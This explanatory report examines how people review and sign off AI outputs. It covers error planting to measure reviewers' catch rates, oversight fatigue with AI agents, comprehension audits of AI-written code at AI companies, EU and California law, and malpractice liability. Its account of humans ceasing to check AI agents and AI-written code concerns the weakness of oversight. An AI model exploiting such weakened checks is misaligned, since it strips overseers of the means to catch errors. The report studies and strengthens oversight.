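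This assumes the auditor finds every error. An auditor who rushes will miss some, which makes the error rate look lower than it is. If the auditor finds only half the errors, a clean sample of 300 rules out only error rates above about 2%.

### The risks of planting errors

An airport's test image exists only on the screen, but a wrong dose planted in a patient's note could reach a pharmacist. The safer design keeps the original draft, shows the signer an altered copy, and blocks that copy from leaving the system whatever the signer does. The software should then reveal the planted error and return the original for review, since the original may contain a real mistake.

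Even a reliable block can let a planted error into a patient's record. If a hospital plants 100 errors a month, signers miss half, and the block fails one time in 100, about six errors a year will get through. If it fails one time in 10,000, one will get through roughly every 17 years. A hospital that can't be that confident in its software should plant errors only in drafts for invented patients, although signers may learn to recognise those drafts.

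Signers may also start to assume that a strange dose is "only a test" and approve it, and they may resent being tricked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors but warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could reuse the results to judge employees' performance, and people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

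A laboratory in Montreal measured its screeners without planting anything. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes how staff there looked at 51,792 smears for 45 to 90 seconds each before the normal screening. If the quick look finds something that the normal screening misses, the laboratory can count a real error. The drawback, as with the Nottingham scans, is that an abnormality both readers overlook is not counted.

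### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents make the capacity problem worse because they ask for decisions while they work. The user has to judge each command, remember the agent's plan, and get their own job done. In complaints collected by Mitchell and colleagues, one developer calls the process "stultifying" and another describes having to "babysit the outputs". These are anecdotes, but they fit Anthropic's test, in which people blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of agents can fail.

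Fatigue is only one reason that people stop checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some deliberately skipped checks when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry. One checked at first, then decided that the AI was "doing a good job" and stopped. Others didn't notice that they had stopped until something went wrong. One participant started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

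The same team then had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%.

In 65 of those attempts, the participant did something beyond the compulsory check, but often this extra step couldn't have revealed the problem. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example showed nothing wrong, while entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect immediately. In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise it.

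When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Successful attempts took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Some of the extra time was spent fixing the code, but a manager who allows six minutes per task is probably preventing many successful reviews.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They checked no more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. This is encouraging for feedback after planted errors, but every participant got the feedback, so practice could explain the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.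 Only six people were in the second situation, so that difference may not be reliable.

### Rotation, separate roles and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI wears away the attention and skill that supervision requires. They propose enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI. They also want people to practice regularly without AI, and they want outputs to be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. Their position paper doesn't test any of these measures.

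Rotating signers is easy if several people can already do the work, but it may replace a signer who knows the patient with one who doesn't. Separating the roles has the same drawback, since someone who wasn't at the consultation is unlikely to spot what the scribe left out. It would be better to remove the doctor's incentive to approve drafts quickly, for instance by not paying or ranking doctors by the number of notes they sign.

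Practising without AI costs little. If writing a note takes ten minutes longer than reviewing one, a doctor who writes four from scratch spends an extra 40 minutes a month, worth $133. We don't know whether four notes a month are enough to preserve the skill, but a hospital could find out by checking whether doctors who practise catch more planted errors than doctors who don't.

### Testing whether staff understand AI-written code

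People at AI companies may already have stopped reading much of the code they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It quotes one OpenAI researcher who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and another who thinks people were still reading it one or one and a half model generations ago. The creator of Anthropic's coding agent has described a workflow there in which software does the reviews and people step in only for exceptions.

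These are individual accounts, and no leading laboratory publishes figures on how well its staff understand AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore measured public AI projects, which may differ from the companies' private work. Excluding mass-submission accounts, about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use still received a human review, much as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for those pull requests, and to 36% for pull requests with signs of AI use.

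Volume could account for most of that. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before, they would leave 35% as many per line. So reviewers may be doing as much work as ever, spread over more code. For accounts that submitted at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%.

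Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and give the people responsible for it short notice before questioning them. The meeting might last 90 minutes and would resemble the oral defence of a thesis. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to explain how it works and why the team built it that way. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the work.

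The number of audits needed follows from the same reasoning as the sample of 300. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. One failure would show that there is a problem, but a company would need many more audits to know how common it is.

This proposal is attractive because it tests the signer rather than the paperwork, but nobody has piloted it. Auditors who depend on the company for access or income may be reluctant to fail anyone, and staff could cram. To address these problems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest outside oversight of the auditors and short notice of the meeting. Staff who understand a design may still overlook a defect in it, so this kind of audit can't replace a measured catch rate.

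### Which measures people have tested

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Limiting daily workload | In use for decades. Nobody has isolated its effect, but three screeners seemed to do worse when they sped up |
| Rechecking a share of cleared work | In use. Catches few errors if the share is 10% |
| Planting errors to measure the catch rate | Tested as a way to measure reviewers |
| Planting errors to keep people alert | Plausible. Rare targets may be too few to help |
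| Telling people what they missed | Promising in one small experiment without a comparison group |
| Breaks, rotation, separate roles and practice without AI | Proposed for supervising AI agents, but not tested there |
| Comprehension audits | Proposed, never piloted |

### A monthly plan for one team

In a hypothetical clinic, AI drafts 200 replies to patients a day, 20 days a month. Each day, 110 of the drafts concern symptoms, drugs or test results and need a doctor's signature. The other 90 are about appointments and forms, and go out unsigned after an automatic check. Three doctors each have four hours a day for reviewing. At five minutes a draft, each doctor can review up to 48 a day, and the software stops sending drafts to a doctor who reaches that limit.

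| Daily work | Drafts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that need a signature | 110 | 550 |
| Extra drafts with a planted error, for invented patients | 5 | 25 |
| Random sample of the unsigned drafts, checked before they go out | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 130 | 650 |

The month's review costs $43,333, including $6,667 for reading the planted and sampled drafts. Somebody outside the team also has to prepare 100 planted errors, which adds $3,333 if each takes ten minutes and that person's time costs as much as the doctors'.

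Suppose that 3% of the drafts needing a signature contain an error, and that catching one saves $1,000. A five-minute review costs $16.67, so it breaks even at a catch rate of 56%. The clinic wants at least 70%, and decides in advance what would make it change something:

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Doctors catch 60 or fewer of the 100 planted errors | Change how they review the type they miss most, then test again |
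| The 300 sampled drafts contain two or more harmful errors | Require a signature for that kind of draft |
| More than 124 drafts a day need a signature | Add a doctor or hold the extra drafts until the next day |

If the true catch rate is 70%, the result will fall to 60 or fewer by chance in about one month in 50. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the clinic will notice in 98% of months. For the unsigned drafts, the limit of two errors would trigger the alarm in about 80% of months if 1% were harmful, but in only 4% if 0.1% were. The limit of 124 allows only 13% growth, so the clinic should start looking for a fourth doctor well before reaching it.

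In the first month, the doctors catch 72 planted errors and the sample contains no harmful ones, so nothing changes. In the second month, the sample is clean again, but the doctors catch only 54:

| Planted error | Caught in month two |
|---|---|
| Wrong drug or dose | 32 of 40 |
| Outdated advice | 16 of 30 |
| Urgent symptom ignored | 6 of 30 |

The clinic doesn't compare the doctors with one another, because each saw only about 33 planted errors, which gives a margin of error of 17 points. It first checks whether the AI system or the difficulty of the planted errors changed between the two months, and finds that neither did. For the third month, the doctors must read the patient's message and note any urgent symptom before the software shows them the draft. This adds 30 seconds to each review, so the clinic lowers each doctor's limit from 48 drafts a day to 43. The three doctors can then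 review 129 drafts a day, one fewer than the current workload of 130, so the clinic plants four errors a day instead of five. It also lowers the trigger to 48 of 80 planted errors. If the doctors catch that number or fewer in the third month, they will stop using AI drafts for messages about symptoms and write those replies themselves.

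## Know what the law requires of the signer

The clinic in that example set its own targets, which are different from legal requirements. A clinic could meet every legal requirement while its doctors missed most errors. Some laws require a person to take part in a decision before it takes effect. Negligence law usually matters later, when someone has been hurt and a court must decide whether the signer took enough care.

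### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, such as by refusing them a loan. A company may still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

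European data protection authorities say in guidance revised in 2018 that a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve" on whatever the software decides. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidance sets no minimum reading time or override rate.

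In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this distinction to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the software's findings. The court considered their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. An organisation that relies on human review may therefore have to prove, with more than a name and a time stamp, that the review was real.

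The EU's Court of Justice went further that December, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that scores how likely people are to repay loans. Banks use the scores to decide whether to lend. A bank had turned down an applicant, who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't count as having made a decision.

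So a bank employee's signature on the refusal doesn't make it a human decision if the score has practically determined the outcome. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. As with override rates, this agreement is ambiguous, because the bank's staff might have checked every application. To show that they had, the bank would need better evidence, such as a log of the payslips they opened or a record of how many planted errors they caught.

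### The AI Act and its two-person check

The EU's AI Act regulates the software as well as the decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and stop the system.

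Nearly all of this concerns what the signer is able to do. A system can have a clear display and a working override button that nobody ever presses. Another article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a qualified overseer can still skim. The best basis for demanding more is the word "effectively", because oversight that catches 10% of serious errors is hard to call effective. Nobody has yet settled how to measure effectiveness. Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards on high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

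The delay is one reason that lawmakers postponed the rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the dates are now:

| High-risk AI system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the date above | Only after a significant change to their design |
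| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design hasn't changed |

Under the same amendment, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must still take measures to support their learning. An AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises may not count as a high-risk medical device, in which case Article 14 wouldn't apply to the cardiologist's notes.

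The Act requires two people to check only one kind of output. When software identifies someone remotely from their body, for instance by matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both can work for the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system, according to the Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The requirement doesn't cover law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This leaves a large gap, since police and border agencies are probably among the main users.

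"Separately" suggests that each person must check the match for themselves, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require hiding the first person's answer from the second. An organisation that wants two independent checks should hide it, as some breast-screening centres do. It should also consider hiding the software's confidence score, which could sway both people the same way.

### California's rule on insurance denials

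California set a more specific test in Senate Bill 1120, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2025. Health insurers may use AI to process requests for treatment, but the software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or other licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may do that, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

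This requirement goes beyond a doctor's name. It lists what the doctor has to consider, so an auditor can check whether the doctor opened the medical history. It applies only to decisions against the patient, so software may approve care on its own, and doctors spend their time on decisions where a mistake would deprive someone of treatment. But state insurance law generally doesn't reach health plans that employers fund themselves, so many insured Californians don't benefit.

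Suppose an insurance doctor refuses a treatment as unnecessary after spending ten seconds on a screen that shows only the software's recommendation. This would break the law in California, even if the recommendation was sound, because the doctor never considered the patient's history. In Europe, it would probably count as a token gesture under the GDPR guidance for much the same reason. If Article 14 applied, the software's maker might still have complied with it, as long as the doctor could have opened the history and overridden the recommendation. None of these laws explicitly requires the insurer to find out how many wrong refusals its doctors catch.

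### How a signer becomes a defendant

A patient who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The usual measure of a breach is the standard of care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgeons' society white paper, describes this as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.

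A doctor can owe this duty to a patient they have never met. In *Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hospital* (1992), the North Carolina Supreme Court held that an obstetrician who had agreed to supervise residents while on call at home owed the residents' patients a duty to supervise with reasonable care. In *Lownsbury v. VanBuren* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court likewise accepted that a supervising doctor could owe a duty to a hospital patient they had had no contact with.

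In both cases, the duty came from agreeing to supervise, not from signing. A countersignature is evidence of such an agreement, and the patient's lawyer can use it to identify the signer. Some of the supervising physicians named in the malpractice cases Kusterbeck describes had never seen the patient, though they weren't necessarily named because of a signature. A doctor who refuses to sign may still be sued. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner had phoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient, who was not admitted and died days later. The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that the doctor could owe a duty because it was foreseeable that the nurse practitioner would rely on his advice.

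A supervisor can be liable for their own negligent supervision, such as ignoring a resident's call for help, or vicariously, for someone else's fault. Vicarious liability usually falls on the hospital, because the hospital, rather than the supervising doctor, typically employs the resident.

This matters for AI because software can't be negligent in the way a resident can. If a resident writes the wrong dose and a consultant signs it, the patient can hold the hospital responsible for the resident's mistake without proving that the consultant was also at fault. When an AI system makes the same mistake, the patient must show that some person or company was at fault, or that the product was defective, and the signer is the obvious person to blame. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still regard the professional as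 responsible for final decisions made with AI help, so the quality of the signer's review may become the main issue in the case.

But to win, the patient usually has to show both that the review was careless and that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose that doctors who read AI drafts carefully catch 80% of wrong doses but only 15% of omitted symptoms. A doctor who never opened the note before signing it can argue that a careful reader would probably have missed an omitted symptom too, but can't easily argue this about a wrong dose. Negligence law therefore gives signers the least reason to look carefully for the errors that reviewers are worst at finding.

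The patient has ways around this. Some US states allow compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome. A lawyer could also argue that the doctor should have opened the recording, or should never have signed for a visit they knew nothing about. The second argument is another reason for a supervisor to certify only specific checks.

### What medical boards expect

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, took the position that physicians are responsible for using AI and for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A physician who follows a recommendation should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from a recommendation should document the reason and be prepared to defend it.

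The federation's guidance isn't law, and each state board decides whether to adopt it. Its principle is sound, because doctors who have to give their own reasons can't cite the software as their only reason. But the guidance calls for a written record only when the physician disagrees with the AI. Writing takes time, so a busy doctor in doubt has a small extra reason to go along with the AI.

Daniel Sokol, whose September 2026 opinion article Sánchez discusses, avoids that imbalance by recommending that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Writing a reason for every acceptance would be tedious in a clinic that reviews 110 drafts a day, so it is more practical to do this only for high-stakes recommendations or a few chosen at random. Sokol also reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims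 in which AI may be a factor. So far, the best evidence on how courts might treat signers comes from experiments.

### Mock jurors and the radiologist who missed it

In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist accused of missing something on a scan. One group of 652 read about a brain bleed, and the other 682 read about cancer. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient. The results are in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

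| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same error in every row. When the AI had found the brain bleed, the share siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist did not do significantly better than in the version without AI.

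Telling people the AI's error rate helped the radiologist a lot in the brain-bleed case and less in the cancer case. Roughly 135 participants read each version, so the drops of six and seven points for cancer could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants saw the two illnesses and their outcomes differently. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and have more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

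That may be true, but the 50% figure is an odd excuse. If half of the alarms are false, this alarm meant an even chance of a bleed before the radiologist looked, which is a strong reason to look again. Participants may have concluded that an AI whose alarms are wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss. It would be far better than that if, for example, only 2% of all scans showed a bleed.

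### One reading or two

The same team then tested whether it matters at what point the radiologist looks at the AI's result. The summary of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) describes the case that all 282 participants read. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and has a CT scan. The AI correctly flags it as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives a clot-dissolving drug, which makes the bleed worse, and suffers permanent brain damage.

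The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other. Participants had been told that radiologists must use "the level of care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists", according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). With one reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) with two readings, close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

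AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but in this case the radiologist who read once had overruled it. Participants may have given credit for a second look, or they may have trusted an opinion that the radiologist formed without help. The study can't separate these explanations because the second version had both features. A third version, with two readings after the AI's result, would have shown which one mattered. Without knowing that, a hospital could pay for a second look when it only needs the radiologist's unaided opinion on record.

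### Cancer doctors who accepted or rejected advice

Many signers approve a treatment plan, which is a different task from spotting a bleed on a scan. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the physicians stood in for the people who would judge a colleague there.

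Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected that advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings are easiest to compare when grouped by the dose that the patient received:

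| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

For each dose, all three groups gave the higher rating to the doctor who had followed the AI. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. Among US adults, the average rating was 0.42 points higher for following the AI with either dose. The effect is modest, and even the lowest average in the table is above the midpoint of the scale.

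Tacconelli and colleagues report that when the AI recommended standard care, participants judged it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it recommended nonstandard care, accepting and rejecting were "statistically equivalent". But the equivalence test was lenient, allowing a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. The German adults' 0.51-point preference for accepting standard advice would also have passed, yet the researchers treat it as a real difference. The data better support the narrower conclusion that US adults saw little difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. The gap in their ratings was 0.13 points, and the data make a gap of more than about 0.4 unlikely.

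### Careful review or agreement?

Disagreeing with AI is legally dangerous when a radiologist dismisses its alarm. Reporting a bleed that the AI missed carries little legal risk, because a mistake there means an unnecessary test, and few people sue over that. The radiology experiments don't show that jurors punish every disagreement with AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". He adds that the resulting caution leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

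Suppose an AI system flags 1,000 scans that a radiologist believes are clear, and the AI is right about ten of them. Following up each alarm costs $300, and each missed finding does $20,000 of harm:

| | Follow up every alarm | Dismiss every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of follow-up tests | $300,000 | $0 |
| Harm from missed findings | $0 | $200,000 |
| Patients who might sue over a missed finding | 0 | 10 |

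Dismissing the alarms costs $100,000 less overall. But the radiologist doesn't pay for the tests and could face ten lawsuits, so the safe choice is to follow up every alarm. If each missed finding did $50,000 of harm instead, following up would be right for the patients too. The radiologist has the same incentive whether or not the alarms deserve attention.

Doctors also get no credit in court for rightly overruling AI, because the patient is fine and there is no case. Courts see the cases where overruling went badly, so doctors who hear about them could easily conclude that overruling is reckless. *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, an article about an earlier US version of the chemotherapy experiment, passes on the advice to accept the AI's recommendation when in doubt. It also quotes a researcher's warning that the results concern liability "conditional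 on harm occurring", and that doctors with a strong opinion that the AI is wrong should still reject its advice. Accepting when in doubt is reasonable legal advice but a risky habit for signers, because doctors in the planted-error experiments already accepted too many wrong suggestions.

The two-reading result is more encouraging because participants rewarded a procedure that can protect patients, even though it didn't in this case, where both radiologists reached the same wrong answer. Negligence law is likewise meant to judge the care taken, not the outcome. But participants knew only that the radiologist had read the scan twice, and someone who glanced at it for three seconds before opening the AI's result could truthfully claim the same. A hospital that has radiologists read scans before and after seeing the AI's result should therefore have them record a specific first answer, with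 a time stamp, before the software shows them the AI's.

The hospital should also track how often the AI's alarms are false at its own site. A radiologist could use those figures to help explain to a jury why dismissing an alarm was reasonable, and managers could use them to see whether radiologists have begun to follow up every alarm.

### What a written case can't show about a trial

Participants in these experiments read a short text alone and answer a few questions, whereas real jurors listen for days to experts who contradict each other, see the scan, and then argue among themselves. Discussion could weaken or strengthen the effect of the AI's alarm. If jurors started with the same opinions as the participants in the brain-bleed experiment, a majority of the twelve would initially favour the patient in about 56% of juries if no AI was involved, and in about 92% if the AI had found the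 bleed. The 17-point difference between individuals would become a 36-point difference between juries, unless the evidence changed jurors' minds.

Doctors win most of the malpractice cases that reach a US jury, but more than half of the participants sided with the patient even without AI, so the percentages aren't forecasts of who wins. The differences between versions of a story are more informative than the percentage for any one version. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded people who didn't finish or who failed attention checks, which removed inattentive participants more thoroughly than any court can remove inattentive jurors. This left 1,202 of the 2,291 US adults who took part.

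Each story also fixes facts that the parties would dispute in a real case. Participants in the chemotherapy study knew that the treatment had caused the harm, and those in the workflow study knew that the AI had been right. In court, the defence might argue that the patient would have suffered the same damage anyway, or that the bleed was too faint for most radiologists to see. The participants in the chemotherapy study also all judged the same case. Nobody has tested whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

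Most claims settle before reaching a jury. The experiments may still matter, since insurers and lawyers negotiate settlements based on what they expect jurors to do, and hospitals write their policies with those expectations in mind. But none of these studies observed doctors at work, so they can't show whether fear of a lawsuit makes signers dismiss fewer alarms. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists the same set of true and false alarms, telling half the radiologists about the mock jurors beforehand, and comparing how many true and false alarms each group dismisses.

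## Divide liability among signer, employer and developer

A patient harmed by an AI error can easily identify the doctor who signed the output. That doctor may not have chosen the software, can't see how it works, and often doesn't decide how much time there is to check its output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

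One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. That was a serious mistake, but it was partly due to a panel they hadn't designed.

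Doctors make a similar complaint about AI. According to a brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, described in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, physicians are in a "no-win" position because others expect them to rely on opaque tools and still hold them fully accountable for the outcome.

The usual argument for a named signer justifies at most making that person explain what they checked, not making them pay for everything that went wrong. The argument is that nobody will check an output unless an identifiable person has to answer for it. A hospital can assume that the developer tested the software, and the developer can assume that a doctor will read the draft, but a named signer can't assume either so comfortably. The evidence that accountability improves checking is mixed, since it reduced students' errors in simulated cockpits but made no significant difference to professional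 pilots' errors.

### When liability improves care

Liability makes work safer only if the liable person can affect the outcome and afford to pay compensation. A doctor who doesn't control the length of the queue can't respond to a lawsuit by spending longer on each draft unless they refuse work.

Ability to pay matters because nobody can pay more in damages than they have. Suppose a small software company has $2 million and its product is likely to cause $10 million of harm. A $3 million repair would prevent all of it. The repair is worthwhile for society, but the company would spend $3 million to avoid losing $2 million. It might sensibly skip the repair and go bankrupt if the claims arrive, leaving $8 million of harm uncompensated.

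Insurance compensates people who are harmed, but it can weaken the incentive to prevent errors. A company saves no money by being careful if careless companies pay the same premium. Malpractice premiums for US doctors depend largely on specialty and location, so a doctor who reads every draft may pay about the same as one who reads none. Insurers strengthen the incentive when they charge more for a bad record or refuse cover until the customer fixes a known fault.

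Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the AMA, told the legal news service Law360 that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm, and many economists would agree. But with AI sign-off, several parties can reduce the harm. The doctor can compare the doses, the hospital can allow enough time to do so, and the developer can make the software produce fewer wrong doses. A liability rule that motivates one of them may make the others less careful.

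### Careful doctors or better software

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this trade-off with a mathematical model. A developer decides how much to spend on making an AI system more reliable and what price to charge. An expert, such as a doctor, sees the price but not the spending, and decides whether to buy the system. If the system recommends a risky action, the expert can pay to check the recommendation before deciding whether to go ahead.

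In the model, an AI output is either reliable, and therefore correct, or a hallucination, which is correct half the time. A system that is reliable 90% of the time is therefore right 95% of the time. Checking exposes some hallucinations but not all. If a client is harmed, the expert also suffers, through a damaged reputation or regret, regardless of who pays the compensation.

Suppose that an operation is worth $10,000 to the doctor, but does $100,000 of harm to the 30% of patients it doesn't suit. The alternative is a safe treatment with no gain or harm. Checking a recommendation takes an hour of the doctor's time, worth $200, and exposes 80% of hallucinations. With these figures, the model's formulas give the range of reliability over which the doctor would check a recommendation to operate:

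| Who pays for the harm | Harm costs the doctor nothing else | Harm also costs the doctor $50,000 in reputation and regret |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 23% to 98% | 34% to 99% |
| The developer | Never checks | 8% to 93% |

Below each range, the doctor chooses the safe treatment whatever the AI recommends, and above it, the doctor operates without checking. A doctor who loses nothing when the developer pays operates whenever the AI recommends it.

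In the model, doctors who pay for the harm make the right choices for society, because they bear every cost of their decisions. Making the developer pay distorts those choices. If the AI is 95% reliable, even the doctor with $50,000 at stake skips the check, although it is still worthwhile. If the AI is 20% reliable, the same doctor checks its recommendations and sometimes operates, although the safe treatment would have been better for everyone. De Chiara and colleagues also find that developer liability makes experts too cautious in some cases. Those experts foresee that they won't check the AI and fear for their reputations, so they don't use it at all.

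Making the doctor pay also leaves the developer with no reason to spend money on improving the software, because it can't charge more for reliability that buyers can't see and loses nothing when patients are harmed. If the developer pays instead, each extra percentage point of reliability saves it $150 per patient when the doctor doesn't check, but only $30 when the doctor does, because the check already prevents 80% of the harm. Better human review can therefore lead to worse software, and De Chiara and colleagues show that this loss can outweigh the review's benefit to society.

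They conclude that the expert should be liable only where it is critical to get someone to check the AI's work. Once the basic technology is good enough to use without that check, the developer should be liable, because this leads to further improvements in the software. The right rule may therefore change as AI improves, even if the doctors and patients stay the same.

The changeover can be dangerous. In the example, suppose that the developer is liable and the AI's reliability rises from 92% to 95%. The doctor with $50,000 at stake now stops checking. Harmful operations rise from 24 to 75 for every 10,000 patients, because the loss of checking adds more harm than the better software prevents. A lawmaker who looks only at the software's test scores would miss this increase.

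De Chiara and colleagues also consider conditional liability, under which the developer pays if the expert checked the output and the expert pays if they didn't. This gives both a reason to take care. It would leave little need for ordinary expert liability, except where experts' reputations hardly influence their decisions. But a court must be able to determine whether the expert checked the output, and an audit log is rarely enough to establish that.

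This theory has no data behind it, and it assumes that courts identify every harm and make the liable party pay in full. It also leaves out the employer. The expert decides how long to spend, whereas some doctors work at a pace set by their hospital.

The assumption that buyers can't see how reliable a product is may matter even more. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier on ordinary products, which found that making users liable was enough if they could pay and everyone could see what the manufacturer spent on safety. An independent count of errors, like the audit of three AI scribes by Fox and colleagues, could therefore give developers some of the same incentive as liability, because hospitals that can compare error rates can pay more for the better product.

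### Comparing the options

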